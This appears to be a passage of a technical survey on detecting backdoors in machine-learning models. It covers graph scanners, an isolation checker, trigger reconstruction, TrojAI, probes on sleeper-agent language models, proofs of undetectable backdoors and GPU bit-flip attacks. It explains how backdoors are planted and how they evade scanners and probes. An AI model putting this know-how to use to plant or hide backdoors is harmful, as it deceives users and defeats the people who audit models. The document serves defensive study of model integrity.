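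The BLIP result also needs a control, because the trigger was a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, which might produce unusual activations even in an unmodified model. Running the same inputs through the original BLIP would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the effect over several layers or by choosing an effect that keeps neighbouring layers similar.

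### What pattern scanners look for

A pattern scanner examines a model file without running the model, so it doesn't need the trigger. It checks the file against rules called *signatures*, each of which describes something suspicious. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, has signatures for architectural backdoors in ONNX files (PAIT-ONNX-200) and TensorFlow files (PAIT-TF-200).

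Signatures of this kind describe a structure in the graph. In the toy spam filter, a suitable rule would match any path that runs from the email to the score, avoids all six weights and passes through a comparison with a constant. It would match whether the trigger was 13 links or 14. A match shows that the structure exists, but not what it is for or who put it there.

Legitimate models contain structures similar to those in backdoors. Many image models have skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers to make training easier. Langford and colleagues point out that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless and widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. The Mish function, a common building block, also consists of several operations in a row with no learned weights.

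An attacker can also avoid a narrow signature by building the same logic differently. Langford and colleagues demonstrated this with NAND, a yes-or-no operation, copies of which can be combined to make any other logical rule. Using only four ordinary operations without learned weights, they found 1,067 exact ways to build it and 7,709 more that were nearly exact. A list of forbidden patterns can't realistically cover them all. They recommend banning every run of operations without learned weights, with exceptions for known harmless ones such as Mish. Such a ban would be harder to avoid but would also flag more legitimate models. Spreading a backdoor over several layers can also keep any single part from matching a rule, and it makes graph comparison harder.

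### What the public scans found

Childress and colleagues report that Guardian scanned about 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories in its first six months. It flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

The figure of 352,000 covers unsafe and suspicious findings in general, as Childress and colleagues explain later in their survey. Their introduction mentions it in the same sentence as "architectural-backdoor–like sub-graphs", so it is easy to misread as a count of architectural backdoors. The number of findings that concerned a model's graph must be smaller, but it can't be worked out from the totals.

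The claim that some of these backdoors are real has a similar problem. It comes from Protect AI's own progress report, which, as quoted by Childress and colleagues, says the new detectors "identified additional architectural backdoors". Guardian also labels one public file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor. But Childress and colleagues call these cases suspicious but unconfirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that the dormant branches can be triggered.

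The more cautious description is right because a scanner's label shows only that a rule matched. Confirming a backdoor would require tracing the branch and showing what activates it. The SoccerTwos model plays a simulated football game, so an attacker would have little reason to choose it. An unusual but harmless export seems at least as likely as a backdoor.

### How many flags would be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has a million models, one in 10,000 contains an architectural backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of the backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 90 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how common such backdoors are.

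There are 100 models with a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of them. There are also 999,900 clean models, and the scanner flags 1% of those, or 9,999. Of the 10,089 flagged models, 99.1% are therefore clean. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The table gives the results for other rates, again with a million models and 90% detection.

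| Models with a backdoor | Clean models wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even with perfect detection, the first row would have 100 correct flags instead of 90, and 99% of the flags would still be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, so a buyer should ask for that figure first, though it is often missing. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) criticises earlier work for testing detectors only on models with backdoors and leaving out the false-alarm rate on clean ones.

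A second check on the flagged models also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will leave 81 correct flags and 100 false ones from the first row, but the two checks together will miss 19 backdoors instead of 10. Real checks are rarely independent, because both are likely to flag the same strange but harmless graph. Tracing the branch by hand or forcing its gate open is a better second check because it examines what the branch does.

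If the inspector can't settle the question, the safest choice is to use another model. For image models, Langford and colleagues propose an alternative: adding a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer alters the image slightly, so the trigger no longer matches what the detector is built to find. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors and reduced performance only slightly. However, the backdoor remains in the model, and the defence depends on the attacker not knowing how the first layer alters the image.

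### Proving that users can't affect one another

Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker tests whether each user's output depends only on that user's own input when the model processes several requests in a batch. A backdoor that steals or replaces another user's data has to violate this isolation, however well the trigger is hidden.

The check works on the model's ONNX graph in three steps:

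1. Give each user in the batch a number, and label every part of the input with the number of the user it came from. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
2. Go through the graph and work out the labels of each result from the labels of the numbers that went into it.
3. Look at the labels on the output. Each user's part must carry that user's number and no other.

During the second step, the checker stores labels in a *shadow tensor*, an array of the same shape as the real data. A full list of users for every number in a large model would take a lot of memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and the largest user number. If one value has the labels (a, b) and another has (c, d), a result that depends on both has the labels

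(min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value from user 1 starts with the label (1, 1). Multiplying it by a weight leaves the label unchanged, because the weight's neutral label, (+∞, −∞), affects neither the minimum nor the maximum. Adding a value from user 3, labelled (3, 3), gives (1, 3). The two numbers now differ, so more than one user has influenced the result. The label doesn't show whether user 2 was also involved, but the check doesn't depend on that. Later operations can't raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so a mixed value can never look as if it came from one user.

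Each type of operation has its own rule for passing on labels.

| Operation | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Replacing negative numbers with zero | None |
| Adding two tensors | Combines the labels at each position |
| Multiplying matrices or finding a maximum | Combines the labels of all the numbers used for each result |
| Rearranging a tensor | Moves the labels with the numbers |
| Generating random numbers | Marks the result as random, so later rules allow for any value |

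Operations that select or overwrite parts of a tensor need more complicated rules, which matter most for detecting the backdoor. In the version that steals data, the detector's output determines whether the attacker receives their own answer or the victim's. The checker allows for either answer without determining when the trigger is present, so the attacker's output has both users' labels and the model fails the check.

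The backdoors for stealing and replacing outputs add 19 operations in total to Gemma-2B, a language model that has more than 4,000. A person could easily overlook them, but the checker applies its rules to every operation. Küchler and colleagues didn't measure how often the checker detects these attacks, because detection follows from the rules.

If a model passes, the certificate means that no user's input can affect another user's output through this graph, whatever values users enter at the tested input sizes. This is a much stronger result than a clean scan or a million passed tests. A failure is less conclusive. For example, if a graph adds another user's number and then subtracts it, the result does not depend on that user, but the labels stay mixed. The inspector has to examine the operation responsible before concluding that data can leak.

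### What the checker found in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 files from 519 repositories in Hugging Face's ONNX Community collection. It proved 361 of them (21%) safe for batching and found leaks in the 269 files mentioned earlier. The remaining 1,050 files got neither result. The checker can only run on a file that is valid, has fixed tensor sizes, processes requests in batches and contains only operations the checker has rules for. A file without a certificate may simply have failed one of these conditions.

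DynamicQuantizeLinear, the dynamic quantisation operation behind these leaks, lets one user's request change another user's result. It stores each number as a whole number of steps from 0 to 255, and the step size depends on the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. Suppose one of user 1's values is 0.5, the largest value in the batch is 8 and belongs to user 2, and nothing is below zero. The step is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the operation rounds 0.5 to 16 steps, which is 0.502. If user 2 sends a different request and the largest value becomes 80, the step grows to 0.314 and the operation rounds user 1's 0.5 to two steps, which is 0.627.

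Küchler and colleagues think this accidental leak might be difficult to exploit. It still violates the property, and it shows that the checker can find problems no reviewer had reported. But the checker can't distinguish an attack from a careless design, so the inspector has to judge which it is from the operation and how it got into the model.

Computing requirements are unlikely to be an obstacle. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a cloud server with 32 virtual processors and no GPU, and each check only has to run once.

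### Limits of the certificate

A certificate covers only the input sizes that were checked. Küchler and colleagues warn that a backdoor could activate only at other sizes, and advise checking every variant that will be used. A service that accepts any batch of 1 to 32 requests and any length from 1 to 4,096 tokens has 131,072 combinations. At 30 minutes each, checking them all would take one server more than seven years. The operator can avoid this by padding requests to a few standard sizes. Four batch sizes and five lengths give 20 combinations, which take at most ten hours to check.

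The checker also can't handle every model. It lacks rules for some ONNX operations, and developers keep introducing new operations. It doesn't support models whose tensor sizes depend on the data or whose code chooses operations while running. Many recent models may therefore need changes before anyone can certify them.

The proof assumes that everything around the graph works correctly, including the server that assembles the batches, the software that stores data between requests, and the compiler. A malicious compiler could add a leak after the check, as in the ImpNet experiment. The proof also doesn't cover indirect leaks, such as one user learning something from how long another user's request takes.

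The certificate's biggest limitation is that it covers only one property, that no data crosses between users. The toy spam filter passes despite its backdoor, because the trigger changes the score of the email that contains it. The vision-language models that Briglia and colleagues backdoored would also pass if each user's trigger affected only that user's answer. A certificate rules out one serious kind of backdoor, and the inspector needs other methods to look for the rest.

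### Why general proofs don't yet scale

*Formal verification* is an attempt to prove that a model follows a rule for every permitted input. If the model is small and the rule is suitable, it can expose a backdoor even when the inspector doesn't know the trigger. In the original spam filter, for example, adding a link to an email can never lower its score, because more links can only raise the first unit's output and lower the second's, and the filter subtracts the second. In the altered filter, an email with 12 links and 4 earlier messages scores 20, but with 13 links it scores −78. The proof therefore fails, and the verifier can report the email that breaks the rule.

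Checking every case is difficult because the number of cases doubles with each added unit. Each of the filter's two units either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so there are four combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and large language models have hundreds of thousands of comparable units. Verifiers can avoid listing the cases by calculating a range for each value, but the ranges quickly become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the final range includes nearly every possible output, and the check then proves nothing. The Batch Isolation Checker avoids this problem because it tracks only where numbers came from, not their values.

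A general proof also needs a precise rule. "More links never lower the score" is easy to write down, but no comparable rule defines a good answer to every question someone might ask a chatbot. If a rule covers only some questions, a backdoor could still affect the answers to the others.

Childress and colleagues consider formal verification promising, but particularly difficult when the compiled model differs from its source definition. The inspector would then have to verify the compiled program, which is usually longer and harder to analyse.

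## Searching weights and activations for hidden behaviour, and the proven limits

A backdoor stored in the weights leaves the model's computational graph ordinary, so there is no extra path to trace or gate to force open. An inspector can examine only the weights, of which there may be billions, and the activations they produce. Researchers have developed several ways to search these for hidden behaviour, but each works only for certain kinds of trigger.

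| Method | What the inspector needs | What has to be true of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger | The weights and some clean inputs | One small change works on many inputs, and near misses have some effect |
| Train a classifier on other models | The weights, and many similar models with and without backdoors | The examples include backdoors like this one |
| Search for memorised text | Samples of the model's text and its internal attention values | It is a fixed phrase that the model memorised from poisoned data |
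| Probe the activations | The activations while the model runs | It appears in an input that the inspector examines |
| Compare with the base model | The weights of both models and a pool of texts | Some text in the pool comes close to it |

### Reconstructing the trigger

Suppose an image classifier labels every picture with a certain small patch as class t. The inspector knows neither the patch nor the class, so they try each class in turn. For each one, they look for a single change δ that makes the model answer t when they add it to any of their clean images x:

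minimise over δ: average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ·size(δ)

Here f is the model and L is a *loss*, a number that is small when the model's answer is t. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Software calculates how a slight adjustment to each pixel of δ would affect the total, adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times.

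A large enough change can make a model assign any picture to any class, so finding a δ proves nothing by itself. The inspector has to compare the sizes of the changes needed for each class. If nine of ten classes need changes to between 70 and 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth probably has a shortcut. Neural Cleanse, a tool from 2019, flags a model on this basis. It can miss triggers spread over the whole image, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues explain in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). FeatureRE, a later tool, searches the model's intermediate values instead of the pixels, and UNICORN searches both.

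The search follows the slope of the model's output, so it needs inputs close to the trigger to have some effect. In the toy spam filter with the added branch, each extra link raises the spam score until the trigger suddenly lowers it. An inspector searching for spam that gets through would follow the falling scores towards fewer links, away from the trigger. Backdoors learned from poisoned data often react a little to inputs that resemble the trigger, but an attacker can train the model not to.

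Text is harder to search than images because a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. A search for one phrase in one prompt would also miss some text backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model and another whose trigger is a set of short strings spread across a conversation.

### Classifiers trained on clean and altered models

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights. The inspector collects, say, 500 clean models and 500 with known backdoors, and calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the largest singular value. They train the classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics, then apply it to the suspect model. Once the collection exists, this takes little computing because the inspector doesn't have to run the suspect model.

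The statistics must not depend on the order in which a file lists a model's units. The toy spam filter has the weights 2, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1. If someone swaps its two units, the list becomes −1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 1, but each email's score stays the same. A classifier that reads the raw list could mistake this harmless change for a difference between models.

The collection also has to resemble the suspect model. A classifier trained on small image models with patch triggers may not work on a language model, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of copies of a frontier model as examples. The classifier may also rely on an irrelevant difference between the clean and backdoored examples, such as how long they were trained. Testing it on models from another source would reveal this.

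### What the TrojAI programme found

The most extensive work on both approaches comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 and extended in 2022. Competing teams built detectors for finished models, and separate test teams evaluated the detectors on models withheld from the competitors. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), calls the backdoors "trojans".

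Classifying weights was fast and worked best on smaller models, when the teams had reference models to compare. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically. Reconstructing triggers took more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Neither method was easy to adapt from one field to another, and moving from images to language took the teams considerable extra work.

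TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut just like a planted backdoor. Reconstructing a trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it. To establish tampering, an investigator still needs the approved version of the model or evidence from the supply chain.

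Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers are so subtle. This is a significant admission from a programme that spent years developing such methods. But "obsolete" goes too far for small classifiers, where the programme's own results show that detection can work.

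### Looking for memorised triggers in language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, to avoid the enormous search. A language model sometimes repeats passages from its training data, and these may include the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. The scanner samples text from the suspect model, collects recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers. It ranks them by their effect on the model's next-word probabilities and on its *attention*, the values that determine how much each token draws on the others. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, or to retrain the model.

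*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant result. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. With only six models, even five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The scanner is mainly suited to fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

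*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the scanner's starting point on a different kind of backdoor, whose trigger includes an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the suspect model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

This is a weak signal, but it isn't a fair test of the whole scanner, because a model can't repeat an obsessive tone word for word as it could a phrase. More sampling would help, since at one in 512, an inspector who drew 10,000 texts would expect about 20 related ones, but they would be hard to recognise without knowing the subject. The approach has a more basic limit in detecting tampering with weights, because an attacker who edits them directly, as in the Handcrafted attack on image classifiers, leaves no poisoned examples for a model to memorise.

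### Signals in the activations

A model has to react to its trigger internally, so its activations may reveal a hidden condition before its output does. The simplest detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds the results. If the learned numbers are 1 and −2, activations of 3 and 1 give a score of 1, while activations of 3 and −1 give a score of 5. An alert threshold of 4 would flag only the second input.

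Training a probe requires examples of the two conditions it should separate, but experiments suggest that these examples need not contain the trigger. The experiments used *sleeper agents*, models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in their input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when such models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

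An AUROC of 99% is excellent for a laboratory comparison, but a detector with that score can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of triggered and clean inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of triggered inputs will also flag about 2% of clean ones, close to the false-alarm rate of the Qwen3-VL activation audit. The researchers had also built the sleeper agents themselves, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train the model to evade it.

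*LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, examines a model's activations in more detail. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They then used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly.

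The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Each layer adds to a running total of values, and removing other features from that total could suppress the switch, while activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. Disabling a feature that responds to the trigger therefore may not remove the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance. Their results show that the condition is visible inside the model, but not that someone who didn't know the trigger would find it.

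If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of one the inspector trusts, the inspector can run the same texts through both and look for unusual differences in their activations. If someone has set the toy spam filter's first weight to 0, the largest differences appear in emails with many links and none appear in emails without links, so the inspector can tell that the edit affected how the filter handles links. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes activations, and a backdoor may cause no difference if its trigger is unlike any of the texts tested.

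In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on leftover differences in activations ranked the only related text second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The related text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". It lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor, so the score led to the right subject but not to the trigger. This is useful for an investigator who reads the top results by hand, although one text from one model is very little evidence.

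### What "undetectable" means

Better tools might overcome many of these problems. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether some backdoors would escape every possible tool. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can tell any customer how to change minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

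The bank's inspector receives either an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor, and has to decide which it is. A detector's *advantage* measures how well it does this:

advantage = | P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags an honest model) |

A detector that flags 70% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A detector that flags 90% of both has an advantage of 0.

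A backdoor is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as n³. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. There are two main versions of the definition:

- *Black-box undetectability*: the detector can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs.
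- *White-box undetectability*: the detector receives the complete model, including every weight and connection.

Both compare the backdoored model with the results of a particular honest training method, so a proof for one method doesn't automatically apply to another.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability by adding a signature check to the model. The modified model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

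The model contains only the public key, so an inspector who read every part of it still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor. No future method of reconstructing triggers could do so efficiently unless it could also forge signatures. Seeing many triggered inputs would not help someone produce a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call *non-replicability*.

This construction works for any model. But the signature check is an added detector with a gate, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who reads the graph. They suggest ways to make it look more like an ordinary neural network but don't prove that these would work. The theorem should therefore worry a customer who can only query the model much more than an inspector who has the model file.

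### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

The white-box constructions add nothing to the graph. They apply to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data, code and architecture but chooses the supposedly random weights so that they contain a hidden pattern.

In the main version, each hidden unit calculates cos(2πu), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a random offset. The trainer chooses the weights so that adding the secret key to the input shifts every unit's u by nearly a whole number plus one half, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, if u is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, u becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Because every unit's sign reverses, their weighted total does too, and the model's answer flips. To anyone without the key, the weights look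 like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to tell the two apart would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. It also gives the attacker less advantage than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

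In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine version with standard Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, and a clean one was 68.4% accurate. The key flipped 86.9% of answers, while a random false key flipped 48.9%, about what chance would give. A stricter setting raised the true key's success to at least 99.8%.

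Six statistical checks of the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to rule out that their checks were too weak, and again found no difference. This control shows that the checks don't raise false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor. A better control would have been a model with an obvious planted pattern.

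The experiment shows that the backdoor can be built in practice, but the claim that it is undetectable still depends on the proof. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too small for the underlying problem to be hard. In the smallest case, the key affected 5 of 64 input numbers, so an inspector who knows the method could try all of the roughly 7.6 million possible sets of positions. The study didn't include a detector designed for this backdoor.

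### Backdoors that no amount of computing can detect

The constructions above rely on limits to the inspector's computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, *statistical undetectability*, which applies even to an inspector with unlimited time. They bound the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any detector could have.

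The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must shrink the input using fixed random weights. In the remaining layers, a small change in the input must cause only a limited change in the output, and a small change in the output must come only from a limited change in the input. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values in a digital image.

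The backdoor makes distant inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making similar inputs produce different answers. This could matter in a system that decides whether two photographs match by comparing the model's outputs for them. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, a backdoored picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original, measured by the model's outputs, than a picture of another boot was.

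If the first layer turns n input numbers into m, the largest possible advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 0.1. "Undetectable" here means that the advantage is small, not zero. The limit is useful only when m is much smaller than n.

Honestly trained models also contain such pairs of inputs, but a dishonest trainer chooses the random weights in a way that lets the trainer make a pair from any input. Nobody else can efficiently find a pair as close, assuming that the same kind of lattice problem is hard. An inspector with unlimited time could find one, but this would not prove that the trainer was dishonest.

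### Extending the proof to pre-trained classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability from networks with one hidden layer of random weights, which few organisations deploy, to pre-trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The attacker adds random noise to some weights in the final layers, and a weak pattern in a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs. Distinguishing this from noise alone is a case of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one such direction. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this when the stretch is weak enough.

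The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which only the noise has been added. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept this copy as clean, because under their assumptions the noise leaves nearly all of the model's answers unchanged. In their experiments, the original and the noisy copy gave the same answer on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test images.

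They then tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on three kinds of classifier and three image datasets, with ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each combination. The table gives the totals.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 (33%) | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 (32%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 (31%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |

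Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than guessing. UNICORN did slightly better, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the backdoors. Chance alone would produce a margin like UNICORN's in about one in 40 such comparisons. FeatureRE usually flagged either every model of a given type or none.

Measuring accuracy, a much simpler test, would have worked on some of these models. The noisy clean ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and varied very little, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%. Rejecting every model below 85% would have caught most of the backdoored models and hardly any clean ones. This wouldn't have worked for the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

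This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only as the layers become ever wider and doesn't say how wide they must be. The advantage may also shrink more slowly than for the signature backdoor. In the experiments, three existing tools performed poorly on these classifiers, but plain accuracy would have exposed some of them, so the results don't show that the backdoor is undetectable. The backdoor was also sometimes unreliable, succeeding on only 61% of triggered images for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, compared with at least 93% for every classifier on CIFAR-10.

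### What the theorems leave open

Each proof covers particular models and depends on particular assumptions.

| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Efficient inspectors who can only query the model | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient inspectors with the full model | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
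| Hidden direction, Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with suitable final layers | Efficient inspectors with the full model | Sparse PCA is hard, and the added noise changes almost no answers |
| Matching inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All inspectors, apart from a small advantage | No hardness assumption for hiding the backdoor |

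None of these white-box proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues that does cover language models, but it uses a form of program scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs. For now, the evidence that backdoors in ordinary language models are hard to find comes from experiments such as TrojAI's.

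The theorems also show only that some backdoors can escape detection. An attacker who poisons a dataset with a simple patch may leave traces that existing tools can find, so scanning is still worthwhile. However, a clean result can't rule out a more careful attacker.

Most importantly for unauthorised changes, the proofs concern an inspector who has no trusted copy of the model. Suppose an approved classifier has a weight of 0.50 and the delivered copy has 0.53. Under Choudhary and colleagues' assumptions, no efficient method can tell whether the extra 0.03 is harmless noise or part of a backdoor. But comparing the hashes of the two files shows that they differ, and the organisation can reject the delivered copy without knowing which it is, because nobody approved either kind of change.

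If the approved model's trainer may be dishonest, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that they followed the agreed method. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or get them from several servers that are not all dishonest, because a trainer who chooses them could follow every other rule and still plant a backdoor. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training. They also suit only customers who know exactly how they want the model trained and are buying computing power rather than expertise.

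## Checking a model that is running or served by someone else

Hashing and inspection check a model's files, but the computer runs a copy loaded into memory. After the file passes the check, an intruder can replace the file or alter the copy in memory, and a hardware fault can also alter that copy. Another company hired to run the model can substitute a different one, such as a smaller or more heavily quantised version that costs less.

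Such differences can go unnoticed for a long time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's servers that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing its most likely next words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was accidental, but a deliberate and less obvious change could go undetected for at least as long.

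### Flipped bits in memory

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells rapidly can make charge leak in the row next to it, which flips a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, for years in ordinary computer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

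The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, in a form of scientific notation. Some bits form an exponent, which sets the number's size, and others give its digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768, while flipping the lowest digit bit changes it to about 0.5005.

Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of flip on five image classifiers that choose between 1,000 classes, so guessing would achieve 0.1%.

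| Bit flipped | What a weight of 0.5 becomes | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 71.26% | 0.08–0.09% |
| A middle digit bit | 0.53125 | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Lowest digit bit | 0.5005 | 71.26% | 71.24% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. With the exponent bit, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the average model's accuracy.

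A few test images would expose that kind of damage. A backdoor would be much harder to notice. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors with bit flips in ordinary computer memory, but they didn't attempt this on a GPU. With only eight flippable bits in fixed places, an attacker would have little control over which weights change.

The attack also required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. The same methods produced no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, and Lin and colleagues couldn't establish why. One possible reason for the A100 is that its memory chips correct single errors internally, which would hide any flips.

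### Ways to watch the memory

*Error-correcting memory* stores a few extra bits with each group of data. Each time the hardware reads the group, it uses these bits to correct one flipped bit or report two. If more than two bits flip in the same group, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value. On the A6000, error correction uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3–10%. Lin and colleagues consider this acceptable for stopping their attack, which seems right for any GPU that several customers share.

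Memory error correction does not detect an intruder writing a new weight, because the hardware calculates matching check bits as it would for any other write. To detect the change, the operator can hash the weights in memory again at intervals. If a hash takes 5 seconds and runs once an hour, it uses about 0.14% of the GPU's time, but a change can go unnoticed for up to an hour. Running it every minute reduces the maximum delay to a minute but uses 8.3% of the GPU's time. The checks should run at random times, because an intruder who knows the schedule could restore the original weights just before each one.

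A lightweight checksum takes less computation than a hash. The simplest kind adds up the weights in each block and compares the total with a stored one. The toy spam filter's weights are 2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. If a fault changes the 2 to 3, the total becomes 2 and the check fails. But an intruder who changes the 2 to 3 can also change one of the 1s to 0, which brings the total back to 1, and the check passes. Multiplying each weight by a secret random number before adding makes it much harder for an intruder to keep the total unchanged.

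| Check | Cost | How long a change can go unseen | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | 6.5% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an A6000 | Until the hardware next reads the data | New values that software writes; some groups of three or more flips |
| Hash every hour (5 seconds each) | 0.14% of GPU time | Up to an hour | Changes that someone reverses before the next hash |
| Hash every minute (5 seconds each) | 8.3% of GPU time | Up to a minute | The same |
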